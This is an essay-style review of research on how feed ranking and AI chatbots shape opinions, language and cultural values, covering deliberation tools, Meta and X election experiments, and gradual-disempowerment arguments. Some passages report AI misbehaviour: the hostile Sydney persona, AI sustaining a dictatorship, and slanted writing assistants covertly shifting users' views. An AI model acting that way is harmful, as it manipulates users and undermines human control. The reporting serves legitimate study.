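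So deliberation also changes preferences, and a government would have heard different answers from these groups before and after it. The later answers deserve more weight, because people reached them after considering other people's views and knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements had pulled groups in one direction, though they could have missed a small effect. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so mediation may explain the convergence more than the algorithm does.

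*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a system designed to win approval from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether it had summarised a thousand opinions faithfully. The model that predicts votes may also misread people who don't write standard English. The article suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, then repeating the process with the tables' statements, so that people can inspect every stage.

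The machine doesn't check facts, and its participants never talk to one another. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. This support matters most for policies that need people's cooperation after the vote, because five strangers who have approved a paragraph may not trust one another enough to carry out what it proposes.

### Keeping the options open

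If nobody knows the right values, it may be best not to choose a single target. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder argues this from how people acquired most of their useful knowledge. In 1860 a party of explorers ran out of food in the Australian interior. They learned from Aboriginal people that the nardoo plant could be made into bread, but they didn't learn the elaborate preparation that made it safe and digestible. They grew weaker as they ate it, and some starved. Aboriginal people had developed the preparation by trial and error over many generations, and the explorers couldn't work it out for themselves.

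Vallinder concludes that people should be slow to lock in values, even democratically chosen ones. People in almost every past era held some values that now look horrifying, and today's values probably include some horrifying ones too. A society should instead preserve many alternatives and let the better ones spread. To do this, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests measures such as free speech, fairly free migration and rules that stop any one country from dominating the rest.

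For feeds and chatbots, this would mean many systems with different objectives and easy ways to switch between them. An experiment that Vallinder cites gives this some support. Ten generations of five people learned a difficult task, each generation from the one before. They did much better when learners had guidance from all five predecessors than from only one. If everyone consulted a single chatbot, they would be a little like the learners with one predecessor, although the chatbot itself has learned from millions of people.

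Variety helps only if something selects the better options, and competition between feeds may favour the one that is hardest to stop using. Vallinder accepts that somebody must arrange the competition so that it leads to better outcomes, which again raises the question of what "better" means. But that question is easier to answer when there are options to compare, because people often recognise an improvement that they could not have designed.

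### If a few steer, or nobody does

Anyone who can adjust a feed to promote kindness can also adjust it to promote a political party. Vallinder describes the extreme case, in which a state uses very advanced AI to preserve its values indefinitely. A dictatorship can end when the dictator dies or when soldiers and officials refuse orders, but an AI doesn't age and could replace those soldiers and officials.

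People have good reason to distrust anyone who offers to improve a culture's values, but leaving the systems alone doesn't remove their operators' power to influence those values. When Facebook's ranking counted a comment as worth up to thirty likes, a few employees were already steering what billions of people saw. Deliberate steering adds a danger, because a mandate to improve people's values would justify building better tools for changing them. The danger is smaller when the people steering choose a procedure, such as letting users set their own ranking, than when they choose the opinions people should end up with.

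The economist Robin Hanson fears that culture will go wrong without anyone steering it. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk by Hanson, who thinks that competition between cultures does more to keep them adaptive than changes within each one. There are now far fewer cultures, and war and famine rarely destroy one, so harmful habits can build up with little to remove them. In *Our Big Oops*, he projects that the world's population and economy will soon peak and then shrink, and that innovation will stop. Small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have doubled in number every twenty years, would come to dominate within a few centuries.

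Three centuries of such doubling would multiply a group about 33,000 times, so the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate staying constant. Vallinder cites an assessment that growth may already be slowing in some such groups. A habit can also be worth having even if it is bad for a culture's survival. Hanson links the drift to more leisure, more democracy and less war, for example. He replies that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, whatever else they value. Even if the forecast is wrong, the argument is a reason not to assume that a culture will do well if no one steers it, and to worry that a few chatbots might make the remaining cultures more alike.

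*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove a protection that culture has always had. Ideas and customs needed people to carry them, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI is the first technology that could take over every human role in culture, from writing songs to choosing, spreading and consuming them. An idea could then spread because models reproduce it easily, even if it harms people. Culture could also change too fast for people to learn which parts of it are harmful.

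Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence over the states around them. In the worse one, an ideology hostile to people no longer needs human followers to survive. Either future would also weaken the methods of choosing values described above, because people would reflect and deliberate with preferences that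 machines had largely formed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for leaving out mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why people would use cheap, personalised material made by AI, but less convincingly why machine audiences would come to matter in their own right, given that people and companies still pay for the computers and decide what the models are for. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such a character from emerging. They could do so because Sydney was alarming and everybody noticed, which would not be true of a slight slant in a chatbot's opinions.

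## Do feed algorithms change what people think?

Ranking changes what people see, and on Facebook it seems to have changed what some publishers and parties posted. Whether it changes opinions is less clear, and this is the first point on which the views described so far disagree. If a feed full of partisan anger makes its readers more partisan, replacing it with a calmer one should have some effect, but that effect should be small if people mostly pick posts that suit opinions they already hold. Researchers have tested this by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and then asking everyone in the study the same questions.

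### Three changes to Facebook

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, designed the tests with outside academics and agreed not to block any results. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Meta advertised the project to 14.6 million Facebook users, of whom 193,880 agreed to take part. It also quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration. He called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

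Three of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some users a newest-first feed. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) removed all reshared posts from other users' feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) lowered the rank of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, for half of its 23,377 participants.

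The table shows how each change affected Facebook feeds. Some figures come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP).

| Change to the feed | Share of posts from like-minded sources | Other differences from the usual feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | Untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43%, political posts up 15% |
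| No reshares | 51.1% | Untrustworthy sources down 31%, political news down by more than half |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | 36.2% | Posts from opposing sources up from 20.7% to 27.9%, uncivil posts down 11% |

People with the newest-first feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ranked one. But none of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. People's positions on political issues did not become noticeably more or less extreme either. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with strong political views, and found no significant effects. Removing reshares did leave participants knowing less about the news, because reshares had brought them reliable reports as well as bad ones.

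People who saw fewer like-minded posts reacted to a larger share of those they still saw, which fits the view that users look for what they already agree with. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in response to the studies that there was "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation (Fortune, 2023). Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason, 2023).

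### How small an effect could they have seen?

Whether an effect is modest depends on what it is compared with. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that all three experiments estimated effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03. By comparison, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years.

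Spread evenly, that rise comes to about 0.003 standard deviations every six weeks, which is about how long participants had been using their new feeds, on average, when they answered the surveys. If Facebook's ranking had caused the entire national rise, and removing it stopped further growth without reversing what had already happened, the experiment would have had to detect an effect a tenth the size of its margin of error.

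The experiments briefly changed each participant's feed but not the feeds of their friends and family, and they took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Allowing roughly for these limits, Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. The results are therefore compatible with social media having caused all of the rise, though he doubts that it did, for reasons that have little to do with the experiments.

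So "even modest effects" is too strong unless it refers only to effects on one person within weeks. Neil Malhotra, a lead researcher on two of the studies, was more careful in Savchuk's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (2023), calling the role of social media "potentially overstated" and adding that it might still have created polarisation in the past.

### Meta's emergency changes

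Meta also altered the ordinary ranked feed while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 emergency changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta intended the changes to slow the spread of viral content and tighten moderation of inflammatory posts. The public does not know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did.

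Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. They argue that this fall may explain much of the advantage of the ranked feed, where untrustworthy content was 41% less common than in the newest-first feed. A rough calculation suggests that the fall can't explain the whole difference. If the emergency changes had caused all of the 24% fall, affected only the ranked feed and lasted throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content without them. These assumptions favour their explanation, since the fall began nearly six weeks into the experiment. But the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures can't be combined precisely.

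Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, and Malhotra said that the research describes only the algorithms of autumn 2020. These points are a better answer to the complaint that they generalised too far than to the complaint about their comparison. The comparison was supposed to be Facebook's normal feed, but it changed partway through the study.

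The dispute mostly concerns what people saw, but it affects the findings on attitudes too. Nyhan and colleagues, for instance, measured attitudes only after election day. If the ranked feed was less harmful than usual by then, the experiment may have understated the harm of a normal one. Bagchi and colleagues also conclude, more encouragingly, that Meta can make its ranking reduce misinformation when it wants to.

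### Switching X's ranking on

The Facebook experiments tested the effect of removing ranking from people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of adding it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using and randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

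This produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started with the newest-first feed, some switched to the ranked feed and the rest didn't. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, about half turned ranking off. The table compares those who switched with those who didn't, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on (95% confidence interval) | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
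| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Expresses anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, measured across all the questions about policy and current events combined. Almost all of this shift was among Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation, for which the estimates were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero. However, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski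 and colleagues (2024) did shift affective polarisation by changing how prominently hostile political posts appeared in users' X feeds.

A five-point effect is large for a change to a feed setting, but the effect on national opinion would be small. About 21% of American adults say they use X, so if all of them had shifted by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations, national opinion would have moved by about one point. The true figure would probably be lower, because the experiment included only active users and most people on X already had the ranked feed.

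### Why off is not the opposite of on

Gauthier and colleagues had some participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. In the ranked feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often than in the newest-first feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3%. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts even in the newest-first feed. Their newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

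Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone's newest-first feed contains 10 activist posts a day. Ranking adds 3 from strangers and, over several weeks, leads the user to follow new accounts that add another 9, bringing the total to 22. Switching ranking off then removes only the 3 posts from strangers, leaving 19. An experiment that only switched ranking off would therefore find a difference of 3 posts, although ranking had added 12. In the earlier equation, switching ranking off removes the push, but following an account has a gain close to 1 because it lasts until the user cancels it.

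Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why the Facebook experiments found no change in attitudes. They may well be partly right, but some of the results don't fit. Nyhan and colleagues lowered the rank of posts from accounts that people already followed. The average participant saw about 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but attitudes didn't change. In the newest-first experiment, the accounts people followed didn't prevent a large change in what they saw, which included far more untrustworthy content and far less incivility.

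Switching on Facebook's ranking also might not have moved opinion as switching on X's did. The political scientist Kevin Munger stresses that Facebook's ranked feed contained less political content than the newest-first one and much less from untrustworthy sources, whereas X's promoted activists. The studies also measured different outcomes. The best-known null result from Facebook concerns affective polarisation, which didn't change on X in either direction, so the platforms don't differ on that measure. A measure of the distance between two parties may also miss a shift of both in the same direction.

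If the accounts people follow sustain the effect, leaving a platform altogether should do more than changing its feed. Two experiments provide weak support for this mechanism. In one, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Cunningham objects that this result depended heavily on a question about which news people had seen, and that the experiment found no significant change in how warmly they felt towards the parties. In the other, deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election reduced participants' reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

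### How much weight the X result can bear

The important comparison, which tests the effect of switching ranking on, involves only 1,206 people, and its confidence intervals come close to zero. The difference between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off is harder to attribute to chance. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined measure of opinion would have moved 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. Instead, it moved 0.02 in a conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off comparison had three times as many people, so it should easily have detected a reversal.

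A more serious problem is that people had chosen their original feeds. Those who chose the newest-first feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and got similar results, but concede that the groups may differ in ways nobody measured, such as a wish for control. Many people in the newest-first group had presumably also used the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and it was the default. If so, the experiment measured the effect of going back to ranking, which could be quite different from the effect of ranking on someone opening their first account.

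Compliance is less of a worry, since about 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from the browser extension showed 89% of its users on the right one. Noncompliance usually makes the two groups more alike, so it would tend to hide an effect. About a fifth of those who began the study dropped out, but at nearly the same rate for both feeds.

The data are more than three years old and come from a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X changes its algorithm constantly, so the results could be different today. In 2026, for example, X boosted predicted replies to friends' posts. An audit by Epstein and colleagues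 in autumn 2024 still found that the ranking suited Republicans' values better than Democrats', but it did not measure opinions. The algorithm's political effect can't be determined from published code either, because that effect depends on what people post and how others react.

This also makes it hard to tell whether anyone at X intended the shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks it could be a by-product of ranking by engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts were conservative. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, which fits this explanation. The same kind of ranking might move people to the left on another platform or in another country.

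### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Critics of YouTube have made a stronger claim, that its recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme videos. This is hard to test because a viewer's history reflects both what YouTube suggested and what the viewer wanted. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two by having software take over from real people partway through their viewing histories.

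The researchers started with the browsing records of a panel of Americans from 2021 and 2022 and chose 125 people, including 93 who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube would learn the same tastes for all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Another always took the top suggestion beside the current video, a third picked at random from those suggestions, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

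On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person's viewing. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Within about 30 moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar, but they lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with longer histories.

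This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender in those years didn't push the average viewer to the extremes. YouTube had substantially changed its system in 2019, so the result doesn't rule out that the earlier version did. The design also has a gap similar to the one in the off experiments. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between a person's choices and the recommended path as the person's own preference. But these people may have used YouTube for years, and YouTube may first have suggested the channels they now look up themselves.

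Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

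The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. The experiments could detect persuasion even within half an hour, since the randomly assigned first video did influence people with moderate views. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments couldn't detect a small effect that builds up over hundreds of sessions, or a large one confined to a few susceptible people.

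### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments change the feed or suggestions for some people and leave everyone else's unchanged. When Guess and colleagues gave someone a newest-first feed, that person's friends still had ranked feeds and shared posts they found there. The person may therefore still have received much of what ranking had selected, only in a different order. One remedy is to assign whole groups of friends to the same feed.

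That would still miss changes in what people post. Milli and colleagues point out this limit in the Facebook experiments, and their own audit shares it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking leads politicians to make 30% of their posts attacks instead of 20%, and then favours attacks so that they fill 36% of the ranked feed. An experiment would compare the ranked feed with a newest-first feed in which 30% of posts are attacks, and find a difference of 6 points. The full effect of ranking is 16 points, but the experiment misses 10 of them because the increase in attacks from 20% to 30% affects both feeds. The parties that complained to Facebook about its 2018 ranking change were describing the part of the effect that such an experiment misses.

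Malhotra suggests studying politicians and the people who work for campaigns and interest groups, because social media might be polarising them even if it has little direct effect on voters. Their decisions also affect people who have never used social media, but the group is too small for an ordinary survey experiment. A platform could instead change the ranking for everyone in a few regions and observe what local candidates and newspapers do. This would work less well for national politicians, because they would still be writing for the whole country.

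National trends reflect all these indirect effects, along with everything else that happened. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of America's polarisation, mainly because of such trends. Affective polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed. From 1996 to 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. It has not risen consistently in other countries, and Americans still get much of their partisan news from cable television and talk radio.

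The evidence about offline groups is weaker than it looks, because people without an internet connection still hear from politicians who have adapted to the feed, and most of the period to 2012 came before feeds mattered much in politics. The comparison between countries is harder to dismiss. If ranking polarises voters mainly by changing how politicians behave, its effect must be much larger in the United States than in other countries where people use the same platforms, perhaps because American politics was already split into two hostile camps.

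## Do chatbots change how people speak, write and judge?

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that models learn from people and that people pick things up from models, though usually over minutes or hours. Almost nobody has tested the full feedback loop, in which developers train the next model on data from people the last one influenced.

### How an AI enlarged a small mistake

The clearest experiment on judgement used pictures of faces instead of a chatbot. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on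 these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. When they changed 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. But when the answers were random except for a 3-point lean towards "sad", it called every set sad. This is the best strategy for a program trained to match as many answers as possible. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and the pictures give no clue which ones, always saying "sad" matches 53%, while saying "sad" 53% of the time matches only 50.2%. Real participants were right 63% of the time, so their answers fell between these extremes. Models may therefore exaggerate people's leanings most on questions that people answer inconsistently.

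New participants then judged 300 sets with a partner. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the partner's and could then change their own. When an AI partner disagreed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% for a human partner. The more important measure is their first answer to each set, before they saw the partner's. Before working with the AI, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time.

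| Partner's answers came from | Participants thought the partner was | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| An AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | | No upward trend (51.5% on average) |

So people learned the AI's bias and did not just defer to it. They were influenced both by the partner's answers and by believing that the partner was an AI. The AI had more influence than human partners partly because its bias was larger. The human partners had said "more sad" only 55% of the time, so there was less bias to learn from them.

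The bias was 3 points in the first group and 11 in the second, almost four times as large. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second program on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing. People in the first group, who worked alone, also corrected themselves, saying "more sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter of the session and 52% after that.

People absorbed much less in another task, where 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their later estimates by about 2 points. In a follow-up with more practice, the bias reached 5 points. An algorithm that was always correct cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so the same kind of learning can improve judgement. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although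 the two effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. The choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier series of experiments, had similarly found that people doing a simulated medical diagnosis task repeated a biased system's errors after they stopped using it. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects they found lasted.

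### Words people say aloud

Unscripted speech is better evidence than text that people have absorbed a chatbot's habits, because they may have pasted the text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, expanded July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers that a classifier, about 90% accurate, rated as spontaneous. To find words typical of ChatGPT, they had OpenAI's models polish texts written by people and checked which words became more common. For the early models, "delve" was at or near the top of the list, which also included "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

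Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so a rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The control is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, with the weights chosen so that the mix follows the use of "delve" as closely as possible before the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an equal mix of two such words tracked "delve" for six years before the release. If those words later appear in 1.1% and 2.3% of episodes, the predicted figure for "delve" is their average, 1.7%. If "delve" actually appears in 2.4% of episodes, it is 41% above the prediction.

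In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. Use of the word changed little in a general sample and fell slightly in sports podcasts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date, words typical of ChatGPT showed no such rise. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, had already found that words typical of chatbots were becoming more common in talks at machine learning conferences.

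Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but the change was statistically credible for only 15. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then it was widely known as a sign of AI writing, but OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to people avoiding the word. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their controls.

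The podcasts can't show whether speakers got these words from a chatbot, from articles or from each other. To test the effect of direct contact, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". When participants described pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present and still used its word 58% of the time, against 23% for the alternative. Only 15 people had noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

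The effect was about as large as earlier studies found between two people talking, so people may just be treating the chatbot as they would another person. Unlike a person, one chatbot talks to millions of people. But people may be more careful about adopting an opinion than about calling a cup a mug, and three minutes is a short time over which to test memory.

### Writing and ideas

Chatbots make text more uniform when people let them rewrite it. Dehghani and colleagues took 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT, half of them Reddit stories and half abstracts of computer science papers, and asked three models to polish them. The fall of 21 to 50% in the variance of writing complexity comes from this study. The effect depended on the model and the request. The variance halved when Meta's Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, but it rose, though not significantly, when the model corrected the grammar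 of the abstracts. The rewriting also removed some signs of who the author was. Software that guessed authors' traits from their writing became less accurate and more often mistook Republicans for Democrats.

The same study followed almost 780,000 real texts over several years. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity fell in Reddit stories, abstracts and local news. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but the decline became almost three times as steep. The share of texts that seemed to be AI-written in earlier months helped predict the variance in later months for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile because the test used data from the previous 20 months to predict each month, which meant estimating about 40 numbers from 63 usable months of data.

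Even if chatbots caused these declines, the way people write on their own may not have changed. Someone who drafts in their own style and then posts a chatbot's polished version makes online text, and therefore the next model's training data, more uniform without picking up the chatbot's style. In a small experiment described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion in view. Seeing the suggestion moved their own wording slightly towards it, but the shift in meaning was not statistically significant.

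In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who got ideas from an AI produced more creative stories, but that these stories resembled one another more. Later studies mostly found that AI makes output more alike, but their estimates of the effect differ. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, put the fall in the diversity of ideas at 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect, but one based on only six results from four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer's review had 61 results from 19 studies, and its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity followed a bell curve, the average piece of work made with AI would be more like other people's than about 63% of pieces made without it.

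The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the model's first suggestion. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's, according to PsyPost. Changing how people use a chatbot looks more promising. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found less convergence when the AI took on varied personas, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

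### Slanted suggestions and neutral conversations

Autocomplete slanted for or against social media can influence people's opinions as well as their wording. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment on this by Maurice Jakesch with more than 1,500 people. Participants whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as those who wrote without AI.

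Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In one, the assistant argued for standardised tests in schools, and in the other it took a side on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Someone who typed "In my view" about the death penalty might see a suggestion that it should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. Participants' opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's on a five-point scale. About three quarters of the people who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

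The suggestions influenced people more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so writing with the assistant had an effect beyond that of the arguments, though it is less clear why. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. They may have inferred their opinion from an essay that the suggestions had steered, or the arguments may have been fresher in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports the second explanation, since suggestions drew writers' attention when they were looking for their next idea, but its design can't prove the cause. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

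The newest experiments suggest that the effect depends on how much people already know about a subject. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an autocomplete tool that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with using the tool to write about something unrelated, writing the satellite story raised support for protecting satellites by 0.67 standard deviations. For science funding, the difference was 0.10 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

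Satellite security is an obscure topic for most people, and science funding is more politically divisive. Within the science funding experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the subject and barely changed among the rest. But the researchers asked different questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. A model's biases also don't always pass to its users. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research on stereotypes as mixed. In one study, people kept writing stereotyped stories even though the AI suggested words that went against the stereotypes.

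The tools in all these experiments were built to push people in one direction. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, instead tested chatbots that were told not to recommend anything. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed list of points written by the same models. On a values questionnaire afterwards, those who had chatted put more weight on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to duties and other people. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot.

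By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. People's values had not become detectably more alike either. The average can move without this happening, because if everyone's score rises by the same amount, the differences between people stay the same. However, a group of 200 may be too small to reveal slight convergence. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot that argued for a moral judgement influenced people for two weeks.

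### Has anyone seen the loop close?

None of these experiments retrained a model on data from the people it had influenced. In their paper on lock-in, Qiu and colleagues made the best attempt to observe that step outside the laboratory. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a website that gave them access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers reasoned that if newer models learn from users and then narrow what users think about, users' messages should become less varied after the site switches to a newer model.

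Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts inside broader clusters. They focused on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. If the tree has T concepts and that cluster has S, then:

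diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

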